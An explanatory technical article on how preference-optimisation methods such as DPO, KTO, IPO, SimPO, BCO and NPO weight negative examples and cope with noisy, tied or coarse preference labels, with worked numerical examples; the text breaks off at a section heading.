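# Learning from negative examples in preference optimisation when error labels are noisy or unclear

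## How models learn from preferred and rejected answers

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about answers. A person, or a second model acting as judge, compares two answers to the same prompt and labels one as better. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The worse answer is a negative example, meaning one that training should make less likely. Negative examples provide information that good answers alone do not, but these labels are often wrong, nearly arbitrary, or too coarse to show which part of an answer is at fault.

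### Raising good answers and lowering bad ones

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These probabilities are tiny, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. An answer with a log-probability of −40 is about 2.7 times as likely as one at −41.

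Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a model only to predict the next token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that the resulting model continues a user's text instead of answering it. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate those responses by raising their log-probability. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this positive learning in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They use "negative learning" for any part of training that lowers the probability of selected outputs.

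Imitating good answers does not teach a model to tell them from bad ones. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, fine-tuned several pretrained models on preferred answers only, and the models barely improved at giving the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Chen and colleagues did not find this surprising, since such training does not show which answer was worse.

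Most preference data pairs a preferred answer with a rejected answer to the same prompt. The alternative is a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a training method for single-answer labels because they are cheaper and more plentiful than pairs. To compare methods on the same data, they split pairs into preferred answers, which they treated as desirable, and rejected answers, which they treated as undesirable. They admit that this is naive. A rejected answer was only judged worse than the other answer in its pair, and may still be perfectly good.

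### From choices to a loss

To train on such marks, most methods assume a particular model of how people choose. The usual one, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives every answer a hidden score, or reward, r. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B then depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

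Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with a score gap of 0 each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to about 73% at a gap of 1 and about 95% at a gap of 3. *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (2025) argues that the model's assumption often fails because annotators are inconsistent or biased. Bradley–Terry does allow for inconsistency, since about 27% of votes go to the lower-scoring answer at a gap of 1, but it cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chen and colleagues point out that most datasets record only one rater's vote or the majority's choice, so a 55% preference and a 99% preference look the same.

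Before 2023 the standard way to use pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs, had the language model write new answers, and updated it towards the ones that scored well. A penalty held it close to the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The goal was to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model)

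where the divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the constant β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the model can drift towards answers on which the reward model is inaccurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a short piece of algebra. Write p(y) for the probability that the trained model gives an answer y, and q(y) for the reference model's. The p that maximises the goal above has a known form:

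p(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The best model, in other words, starts from the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

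r(y) = β log(p(y)/q(y)) + β log Z

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

P(A beats B) = σ( β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B)) )

Training picks the p that makes the observed choices most probable. For a pair in which A is the preferred answer, the loss to minimise is the negative logarithm of that probability:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log(p(A)/q(A)) − β log(p(B)/q(B)) )

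The quantity β log(p(y)/q(y)) is the implicit reward of an answer. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The reward margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer, A, minus that of the rejected answer, B. Each update on a pair has one part that raises A's log-probability and another that lowers B's, so DPO combines positive and negative learning in one step.

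In the original tests of DPO, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF's. Developers still use DPO. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes two rounds of it.

### A worked example

This example uses one pair of answers with invented log-probabilities and β = 0.1, the value in the second Apertus round. The reference model gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

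| | Preferred answer A | Rejected answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before training | −40 | −35 |
| Log-probability after some updates | −39 | −38 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
| Implicit reward after the updates | +0.1 | −0.3 |

Before training, the model is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards and the margin between them are zero. The modelled chance that A wins is σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Every pair starts with this loss, however obvious or doubtful the choice. After the updates, the margin is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4, the modelled chance that A wins is about 0.599, and the loss is 0.513.

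The usual training measure is reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. This pair now counts as a success because A has the higher reward. But the model is still 2.7 times as likely to write B as A, down from 148 times at the start. The pair therefore still fails on ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher probability. Chen and colleagues think ranking accuracy matters more in practice, since models draw their answers from p and not from the ratio of p to q.

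The loss depends only on the size of the margin, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. If A had fallen to −42 and B to −41, the changes would be −2 and −6, the margin would again be 0.4, and the loss would still be 0.513.

β sets how much reward a given change in log-probability from the reference model produces. The two answers in the table moved apart by 4 units of log-probability. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, that change would give a margin of 2 and a loss of only 0.127, so moving them further apart would reduce the loss very little. A large β therefore keeps the model closer to its reference than a small one does.

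### Fixed datasets and fresh answers

In its original form, DPO trains offline on a fixed set of answer pairs, which other models may have written. In online methods, the current model writes new answers and a judge or reward model evaluates them during training.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training with the same loss, a close relative of DPO's, so that only the source of the answers differed. On four datasets, online training generally did better at the same distance from the reference model, and its best results were higher. Extra human information does not explain the gap, because the preference model that labelled the fresh answers had learned from the same fixed pairs used in offline training. Wider coverage or better answers in the data did not convincingly explain it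 either. Offline training did improve when its data came from a model close to the one being trained.

*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a separate preference model matches the true preference probabilities more closely than the implicit reward does. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Tang and colleagues found that offline training produced models that were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating text, with little correlation between the two skills.

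A rejected answer in a fixed dataset may be one the model would almost never write, whereas a freshly sampled one always comes from the model itself. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that fresh sampling can work only with what the model produces, so an error that never appears in the samples gets no label. Apertus 1.5 was trained both ways, first with DPO on a static dataset and then in an online round that kept a dataset's prompts but discarded its answers and labels.

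### The data and tests that recur

HH-RLHF is one of three datasets used in most experiments on this subject. It comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn picked the more helpful of two replies or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The main collection has about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons.

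*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected answers to 63,967 instructions, using four models from a pool of 17 for each, and had GPT-4 instead of crowdworkers score every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the version that most DPO experiments use, the preferred answer is the one with the highest score and the rejected answer is a random pick from the other three (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, 2025).

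AlpacaEval 2 tests models on 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers against its own, and the model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a statistical correction for the judge's preference for long answers, and many papers report the corrected win rate.

### Four defects of an error signal

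"Noisy labels" can mean several things, and a remedy for one of them need not touch the others.

The simplest defect is a label flip, where the preferred and rejected labels are swapped. Training then pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction. If the labels on A and B in the worked example were swapped, the updates that cut the loss from 0.693 to 0.513 would instead raise it to 0.913, so training would reverse those updates. It is hard to say how common flips are in real data. On about 320 HH-RLHF comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, and a disagreement does not prove that either side made a mistake.

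Many disagreements may come from near-ties, where neither answer is clearly the right one to mark as preferred. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward gap of 0.2 means that 55 raters in 100 choose one answer and 45 the other. DPO treats whichever vote it gets as a clear win, even though no rater is mistaken. Figures from Rafailov and colleagues are consistent with this. Their human judges agreed with each other 87% of the time when one method's summaries won only 17% of comparisons, but 65% of the time when the split was 58 to 42.

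Developers handle near-ties in different ways. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons with the weakest stated preference and gave the rest equal weight. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) uses a reward model's win probability, so that a 55% preference counts for less than a confident one. For *Olmo 3* (2025), another open model, the developers made the rejected answers worse to widen the gap, because they had found that strong contrast was critical to any gain from DPO.

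A label can also be correct but too coarse. Suppose a ten-step solution to a maths problem goes wrong at step seven, and a program that checks only the final result marks it as a failure. The answer's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so training to reduce it tends to lower the probability of the six correct steps as well as the mistake. Checking the final result more carefully would not help, because that label doesn't identify where the error occurred. UltraFeedback includes a written critique of every answer, but a pair containing only the preferred and rejected texts leaves it out.

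The last defect is consistent bias in the judge. Random flips partly cancel out over many pairs, but a biased judge repeats the same mistake, and more data reinforces it. Such a bias can be large. Dubois and colleagues found that one GPT-4 model's uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to be detailed. The risk grows as developers move to open-ended tasks, where a model scores answers against a list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend strongly on the quality of the verifier, the program or model that marks the answers. Human judges also make consistent mistakes. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had instructions to reward honesty but often preferred replies with broken web links. The preference models that Anthropic trained on their choices strongly favoured a fluent account of US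 presidential elections, with the wrong number of electors, over an admission of not knowing.

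## How much weight each method gives a negative example

Training uses the gradient of the loss to find the small change to a model's parameters that reduces the loss fastest. For a negative example, every standard method normally produces an update that lowers the answer's log-probability. The methods differ in the size of that update because each multiplies it by its own gradient weight. In most methods, this weight depends on how much training has already changed the model's probabilities for that example. An answer with a weight near zero has almost no influence on training.

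### Losses that compare two answers

DPO, IPO and one form of SLiC depend on a pair only through its reward margin, m = r(A) − r(B). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that they belong to one family, in which each loss applies a different convex function f to m. Reducing f(m) raises A's log-probability and lowers B's with the same weight, −βf′(m), where f′ is the slope of f. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out this rule. The formulas below omit β because it multiplies every weight in a training run equally.

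DPO's function is −log σ(m), which gives

DPO weight = σ(−m)

This weight is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong result, B beating A. In the worked example above, the weight starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.401 once the margin reaches 0.4. With the labels swapped, the margin would be −0.4 and the weight 0.599. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate when trained on a version of the loss without this weight.

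IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses a squared loss. In the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) prints, the loss is (m − 1/2)², so

IPO weight = 1 − 2m

*Cal-DPO* (2024) writes the same loss in unscaled log-probabilities, which changes it only by a constant factor. IPO's weight has no upper limit, and reaches 13 at a margin of −6. It falls to zero at a margin of 1/2 and is negative beyond that, where the update raises the rejected answer's probability. IPO therefore pushes the margin towards a fixed value, while DPO always pushes it higher, though less strongly as it grows.

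SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses a hinge loss, written in *Cal-DPO*'s notation as max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. The weight is 1 for every pair with a margin below 1 and 0 for every pair above it, so a pair the model ranks slightly wrong gets the same weight as one it ranks badly wrong. SLiC's original loss compared the two answers without a reference model, applying the hinge directly to log p(A) − log p(B). It also had a second term to keep the model's ordinary answers likely.

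*SimPO* (2024) also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and asks the preferred answer to win by at least a fixed amount γ. With |A| and |B| for the two lengths in tokens, its margin is

m = β log p(A)/|A| − β log p(B)/|B| − γ

and its weight is again σ(−m). The update on each answer is also divided by that answer's length. In DPO the update sums over all tokens, so a long answer can produce a much larger update than a short one with the same weight.

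### Losses for single answers

KTO takes its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. A single answer has no partner to compare it with, so KTO compares it with a reference point called z0. For a negative answer B, the loss is

m = β(z0 − log(p(B)/q(B)))

KTO loss = λ_U × (1 − σ(m))

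For a desirable answer, the two terms inside the bracket swap places and λ_D replaces λ_U. The constants λ_D and λ_U, both 1 by default, set how much desirable and undesirable answers count.

In principle, z0 is the divergence between the trained model and the reference model, which is the average of log(p/q) over answers generated by the trained model. Generating those answers during training would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, average log(p/q) over these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. Every example in the batch shares this value, which is held constant when computing the gradient.

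The reference point, z0, discourages crude solutions such as making every kind of answer more likely. That would raise z0 along with the reward of the desirable answers, so their loss would not improve. Removing z0 lowered scores by 3.6 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

The slope of σ gives the weight, again without the constants:

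KTO weight = σ(m) × (1 − σ(m))

The weight KTO gives a negative example is largest at a margin of zero, where it equals 0.25, and falls off equally on both sides. It falls off because KTO's loss on a negative answer always lies between 0 and λ_U, and a smooth curve that keeps falling between two limits has to flatten at both ends. DPO's loss has no upper limit, so its slope stays steep however wrong the model is.

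Ethayarajh and colleagues state in Proposition 4.1 that KTO's update on an answer tends to zero as the answer's implicit reward tends to plus or minus infinity. For a negative answer, a very low reward means that training has already made the answer much less likely, so it needs little further correction. A very high reward means that the model has become much more likely to write an answer marked undesirable, but KTO nearly stops correcting it. They suggest that this may protect training from mislabelled answers, but warn that the model could fail to learn from difficult examples it needs. To reduce such underfitting, they suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

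*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced BCO, which also learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks but keeps DPO's logarithm. Its loss is −log σ(r(A) − δ) for a good answer and −log σ(δ − r(B)) for a bad one, where δ is its reference point. With m = δ − r(B), the weight on a bad answer is σ(−m), which stays high when r(B) is above δ.

The logarithm also ties BCO to DPO. Suppose a good and a bad answer do form a pair, and write a = r(A) − δ and b = δ − r(B), so that a + b is DPO's margin. BCO's combined loss is

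log(1 + e^(−a) + e^(−b) + e^(−(a+b)))

DPO's loss is the same expression without the two middle terms, so BCO's loss is always larger, and reducing it lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. The gap between the two losses is smallest when a = b, meaning δ is halfway between the two rewards. For unpaired data, BCO therefore sets δ halfway between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

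NPO (negative preference optimisation) uses negative examples alone. It comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove private or harmful material from a trained model. The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which just keeps lowering the log-probability of the unwanted text with a constant weight of 1. This has no stopping point and can wreck the model. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) instead took DPO's loss and deleted the preferred answer from it. As *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) writes it, the loss on an answer B is

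NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (p(B)/q(B))^β)

NPO gives a negative example B a weight of 2σ(r(B)), the slope of its loss with respect to log p(B). This weight is 1 at the start of training, the same as in gradient ascent, and shrinks as B becomes less likely relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, the weight is about 0.85 after the log-probability has fallen by 3, and 0.005 after it has fallen by 60. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 throughout training and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

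This fading weight has a drawback. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the two methods and found that NPO removes the unwanted material less strongly but damages the rest of the model less. *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) replaces NPO's comparison to the reference model with the answer's average log-probability per token, much as SimPO does for pairs. The weight therefore depends on how probable the answer is now, not on how far its probability has fallen.

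### The weights side by side

The table puts all seven methods on a common scale. A negative m always means the example is on the wrong side of its comparison, though each method measures that differently. The weights leave out constant multipliers: β, λ, NPO's factor of 2, and SimPO's division by length.

| Method | m for a negative answer B | Weight | m = −6 | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
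| DPO | r(A) − r(B) | σ(−m) | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| SimPO | per-token score of A minus that of B, minus γ | σ(−m) | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| BCO | δ − r(B) | σ(−m) | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| NPO | −r(B) | σ(−m) | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.0025 |
| KTO | βz0 − r(B) | σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) | 0.0025 | 0.105 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.0025 |
| SLiC (hinge) | r(A) − r(B) | 1 if m < 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
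| IPO | r(A) − r(B) | 1 − 2m | 13 | 5 | 1 | −3 | −11 |

Comparisons along a row are more informative than comparisons down a column, because a higher learning rate can make up for a lower weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a learning rate for KTO that is two to ten times DPO's. But the learning rate can't change how the weight varies with the margin. DPO gives its largest weights to negatives that get almost no weight in KTO. At a margin of −6, DPO's weight is twice its value at zero, while KTO's is a hundredth of its value at zero.

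How often this matters depends on how far margins spread in practice. KTO's weight drops to half its peak at a margin of about −1.8. With β = 0.1, the negative answer's log-probability has then moved about 18 units in the wrong direction relative to the reference point. Over a 300-token answer, that is a change of only about 6% in each token's probability. Between margins of −1 and 1, KTO's weight varies only between 0.20 and 0.25, so KTO treats hard and easy negatives almost alike.

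The shape of the curve may matter less among the pairwise losses than the table suggests. Tang and colleagues found experimentally that different losses of this kind reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, although the best settings differed from loss to loss.

KTO's flat ends can also affect desirable answers. In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with KTO on HH-RLHF. The average response length grew from 113.6 to 235.6 during training, and the win rate fell by 6.64%. They suggest that updates on earlier examples make the model forget desirable answers that come later in the data. By the time KTO reaches those answers, their rewards are so low that KTO gives them almost no weight. They did not test this explanation directly, and an ablation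 by Ethayarajh and colleagues suggests otherwise, since replacing KTO's saturating curve with a logarithmic one made their model worse.

### Every margin starts at zero

At the first training step, neither DPO nor KTO gives hard examples more weight than easy ones. The model is still identical to its reference, so every DPO margin is zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5. KTO's z0 is also zero, so all its examples get a weight of 0.25.

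In the worked example, the reference model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −35, so it misranks the pair. It would correctly rank a second pair with these numbers swapped. At the first training step, DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5. If all the answers are 20 tokens long, β is 2 and γ is zero, SimPO gives the misranked pair a weight of 0.62 and the correctly ranked pair 0.38. SLiC's original loss can also separate such pairs at this step, but only by whether they fall above or below its threshold.

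Examples with equal weights can still produce updates of different sizes, because the weight multiplies the gradient of the answer's log-probability, and that gradient is larger for some answers than for others. Long answers contribute more tokens, and a low-probability token generally produces a larger gradient than a high-probability one. DPO's first step can therefore move some examples much further than others, but not because the model ranks them wrongly.

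Once training is under way, the margins begin to differ, but they measure how far the model has moved since the start, not how it currently ranks the answers. After the updates in the worked example, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped, even though the model still ranks the pair wrongly. A pair that the model ranked correctly all along would have the same weight if its margin had also grown to 0.4. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe KTO as ignoring data that is too difficult, where "difficult" likewise means only that training has so far moved the answer a long way in the wrong direction. A wrong answer that the model found very likely from the start, and still does, is not difficult in this sense.

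### Does DPO pull harder on the rejected answer?

According to an influential argument from 2024, it does. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, set out to explain why models trained with DPO seemed to learn what to avoid better than what to write. They defined x1 = p(A)/q(A) and x2 = p(B)/q(B), and worked out how steeply the DPO loss changes with each. Ignoring signs, the slopes are

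for x1: βσ(−m)/x1

for x2: βσ(−m)/x2

The slope for the preferred answer divided by the slope for the rejected answer is x2/x1. As training raises x1 and lowers x2, this ratio falls below 1 and keeps shrinking. Feng and colleagues concluded that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of preferred ones. In the worked example, x1 has reached 2.72 and x2 has fallen to 0.05, so the slope for the rejected answer is about 55 times as steep as the slope for the preferred one.

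The paper contained no experiments, but others used the idea. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the ratio in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* to help argue that preference training works in models that handle images because of the rejected answers. *3D-Properties* (2024) derived the slopes of IPO and SLiC in the same way and found the same division by the answer's own probability.

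Most of this asymmetry comes from the choice of variable. A change of 0.01 is a fifth of x2 but less than half a percent of x1, so the loss naturally changes more when the change is in x2. A fair comparison uses equal proportional changes, which means taking slopes with respect to log-probabilities. By the chain rule, this multiplies the first slope by x1 and the second by x2, and both then equal βσ(−m). Wang and colleagues likewise give DPO's positive and negative parts the same weight.

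But this does not prove that the two log-probabilities move by equal amounts. Gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters, which the two answers share. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to those parameters, and w the common weight. After a small step of size η,

change in log p(A) ≈ ηw(|g_A|² − g_A·g_B)

change in log p(B) ≈ −ηw(|g_B|² − g_A·g_B)

where g_A·g_B measures how far the two gradients point the same way. If g_B is longer than g_A, the rejected answer falls by more than the preferred answer rises. So Feng and colleagues' conclusion may well be true of a given pair, but x2/x1 is not the reason, and the ratio cannot be used to predict when it will happen.

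The two halves of the update can also affect training differently, even though they have equal weights. Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, collected answers from the finished model, and checked which half of the update had moved earlier checkpoints towards those answers. On prompts like those in the training data, the positive half accounted for most of the movement and the negative half had no clear effect. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the positive half initially moved the model towards its final answers while the negative half moved it away, and later the roles reversed. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, showed a similar reversal.

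Some losses weight positive and negative examples unequally by design. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by that answer's length, so the shorter answer gets the larger multiplier. In the version of SLiC in *3D-Properties*, an extra term keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer even after the hinge term reaches zero. KTO lets the developer set any imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples through the weights λ_D and λ_U.

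### When most of the data is negative

These two constants matter most when one kind of feedback is scarce. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that

λ_D × (number of desirable examples) / (λ_U × number of undesirable examples)

lies between 1 and 1.5. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones and λ_U = 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment, and think it favours desirable answers because most benchmarks reward good output more than they punish bad output. For a task such as preventing toxic replies, they suggest that the balance might need to tip the other way.

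To test how well this weighting works, researchers discarded growing shares of the desirable answers before training Llama-7B. Even with 90% of them gone, KTO did better than DPO trained on the full set of pairs when λ_D, the weight on desirable answers, was set to 13.33. In a second test, on the OpenAssistant dataset, they kept just one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data and left no pairs. Mistral-7B trained with KTO on this reduced data had a win rate of 63.1% against the dataset's own answers, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO on all the data. The 90% intervals are nearly four points either way, so this second test shows that KTO can manage without pairs, but not that it beats DPO.

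Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desirable answers in HH-RLHF, leaving roughly 1,700 against 170,000 undesirable ones. They reweighted the loss so that the two groups counted equally, as recommended. KTO's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by the language model DeepSeek-V3, was 22.56%, and the trained model produced long runs of repeated and meaningless tokens. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not solve the problem. When they discarded 99% of the undesirable answers instead, KTO's win rate was 48.33%. KTO therefore performed much better with very few negative examples than with very few positive ones, so imbalance alone does not explain the failure.

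Weighting the loss on the 1,700 desirable answers by 100 makes them count as much as 170,000, but it adds no new examples of good answers. It also makes training uneven. Guo and colleagues used batches of 64 examples. If the examples arrive in random order, about half of those batches contain no desirable answer, so the update only makes answers less likely. In the earlier test, with batches of 32 and one desirable answer in eleven, only about one batch in twenty would contain no desirable answer.

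The 22.56% is still not a verdict on everything KTO could do. Guo and colleagues were proposing a rival method, PRO, and its version for single answers did even worse at first, with a win rate of 5.57%. It recovered only when they tuned α, a constant that controls how strongly the loss holds the model near its reference:

| Method and setting, with 99% of desirable answers discarded | Win rate |
|---|---|
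| KTO, groups reweighted to count equally | 22.56% |
| PRO, α = 2.5 | 5.57% |
| PRO, α = 10 | 35.24% |
| PRO, α = 17.5 | 57.21% |
| PRO, α = 25 | 52.02% |

The best setting beat the 53.37% that PRO reached on the full dataset. KTO has no separate constant of this kind, and Guo and colleagues do not report trying to tune λ_D and λ_U beyond equal weighting. Their result still shows that KTO's standard recipe, which worked at a ratio of one to ten, can fail badly at one to a hundred.

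BCO's reference point, δ, causes a problem of its own when the data are lopsided. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts BCO to imitate one user's writing, treating that user's texts as positive examples and the much larger stock of other people's texts as negative ones. Ma and colleagues point out that BCO in practice averages rewards over the whole batch, so δ drifts towards the larger group. Suppose that positive answers have a reward of 1 and negative answers −1, with ten negatives for every positive. Setting δ halfway between the two rewards, at 0, would give every answer a weight of 0.27. The batch average is −0.82, which raises the weight on each negative answer to 0.45 and cuts the weight on each positive one to 0.14. The drift therefore adds to the imbalance already in the data. They avoid it by keeping a separate running average for each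 group and setting δ halfway between the two averages.

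## Whether training corrects the negatives a model finds hard

A large gradient weight increases an example's effect on the model's update, but training can still fail to correct the model's error. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely corrects the ranking of a pair that the model ranks wrongly before training, even when that pair is in the training set. This finding is the main evidence that preference training neglects hard negatives, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) lists it among DPO's known limitations. But "hard" and "neglect" each have more than one meaning here, and the evidence is much stronger for some meanings than for others.

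### Four meanings of "hard"

A pair is misranked when the reference model gives the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which a crowdworker preferred a long paragraph of advice to the reply "You're welcome" at the end of a conversation about VPN services. Their Pythia-2.8B reference model gave the short reply a log-probability 457.6 higher than the long one.

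A late-learned pair is one that takes a long time to fit in training. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured learning time as the step after which a held-out pair's reward margin stays above 0.4. They followed 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 DPO runs, with ten training subsets for each of four models. The pairs passed the threshold in much the same order in every run, so the order of the training examples does not fully explain why some pairs are learned late.

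In a small-gap pair, the judge gave both answers nearly the same quality score. GPT-4 often gave UltraFeedback's preferred and rejected answers identical scores (*When Data is the Algorithm*, 2025).

A near-miss negative is a wrong answer that looks plausible to the model. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025), a paper on training models to call software tools, includes a pair in which the right and wrong calls differ by a single parameter.

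These tests can give different results for the same pair. In the worked example above, the reference model misranks the pair by 5 units of log-probability, so with β = 0.1 the trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the margin exceeds 0.5. At a margin of 0.45, the pair would pass Gao and colleagues' test, although the model would still be more likely to write the rejected answer.

A small-gap pair may fail that test even when the model has learned the preference correctly. If 55 of 100 raters prefer A, the matching Bradley–Terry margin is 0.2, so a model that learned this preference exactly would never pass a threshold of 0.4. The two tool calls, by contrast, have almost the same text but differ greatly in quality, because one is right and the other is wrong.

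Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, found similar conflicts in real data. Earlier work had improved training by choosing pairs with a wide gap in a reward model's scores, or pairs with a narrow gap in the language model's implicit rewards. Huang and colleagues show a pair with a wide gap on both measures, which is good data by the first rule and poor data by the second. In another pair, the preferred answer scored 6.2 higher than the rejected one under the reward model but 5.5 lower under the implicit rewards. The rejected answer was the correct one, so the implicit rewards ranked the pair correctly.

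### Two meanings of "neglect"

A model can fail to learn from a negative because the loss gives it little weight. KTO's loss does this at both ends of its curve, where it saturates. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO's reference point, z0, as controlling that saturation. A model can also fail to learn from a negative that gets plenty of weight, which is the usual criticism of DPO.

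DPO gives extra weight to pairs with a negative reward margin, whereas Chen and colleagues studied pairs where the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. *FocalPO* (2025) treats these as the same pairs when it describes DPO as emphasising pairs that the model struggles to rank, then cites Chen and colleagues' finding as evidence that DPO cannot correct them.

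### How few rankings DPO corrects

Chen and colleagues first measured ranking accuracy in released models, using 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. Most of the preference-tuned models scored below 60%. On the HH-RLHF test set, the four tuned models scored between 46.1% and 46.7%. Two of them were also tested before DPO, and their scores had barely changed. Zephyr-7B went from 46.2% to 46.5%, and Tulu-2-7B from 46.7% to 46.1%. One synthetic dataset was much easier, but DPO still raised Zephyr's score only from 78.9% to 79.6%. Scores on UltraFeedback were under 2%, but there a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order, which random guessing would do only about 4% of the time.

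Released models may never have trained on these pairs, so Chen and colleagues also used DPO to train GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, three times each, and tracked 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after validation loss had started to rise. They acknowledge that using a single dataset for all nine runs is a limitation.

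DPO can fit difficult pairs if training goes on for long enough. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* reports training Pythia-1.4B with DPO on HH-RLHF training pairs whose labels were assigned at random. The training loss fell close to zero at every β tested, while the loss on correctly labelled validation pairs rose. A separate reward model could not fit the random labels, and its loss stayed near that of random guessing. So DPO can memorise almost any labelling of its training pairs, but Chen and colleagues found that it has not corrected the misranked ones by the time a developer would sensibly stop.

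### How far the loss has to fall

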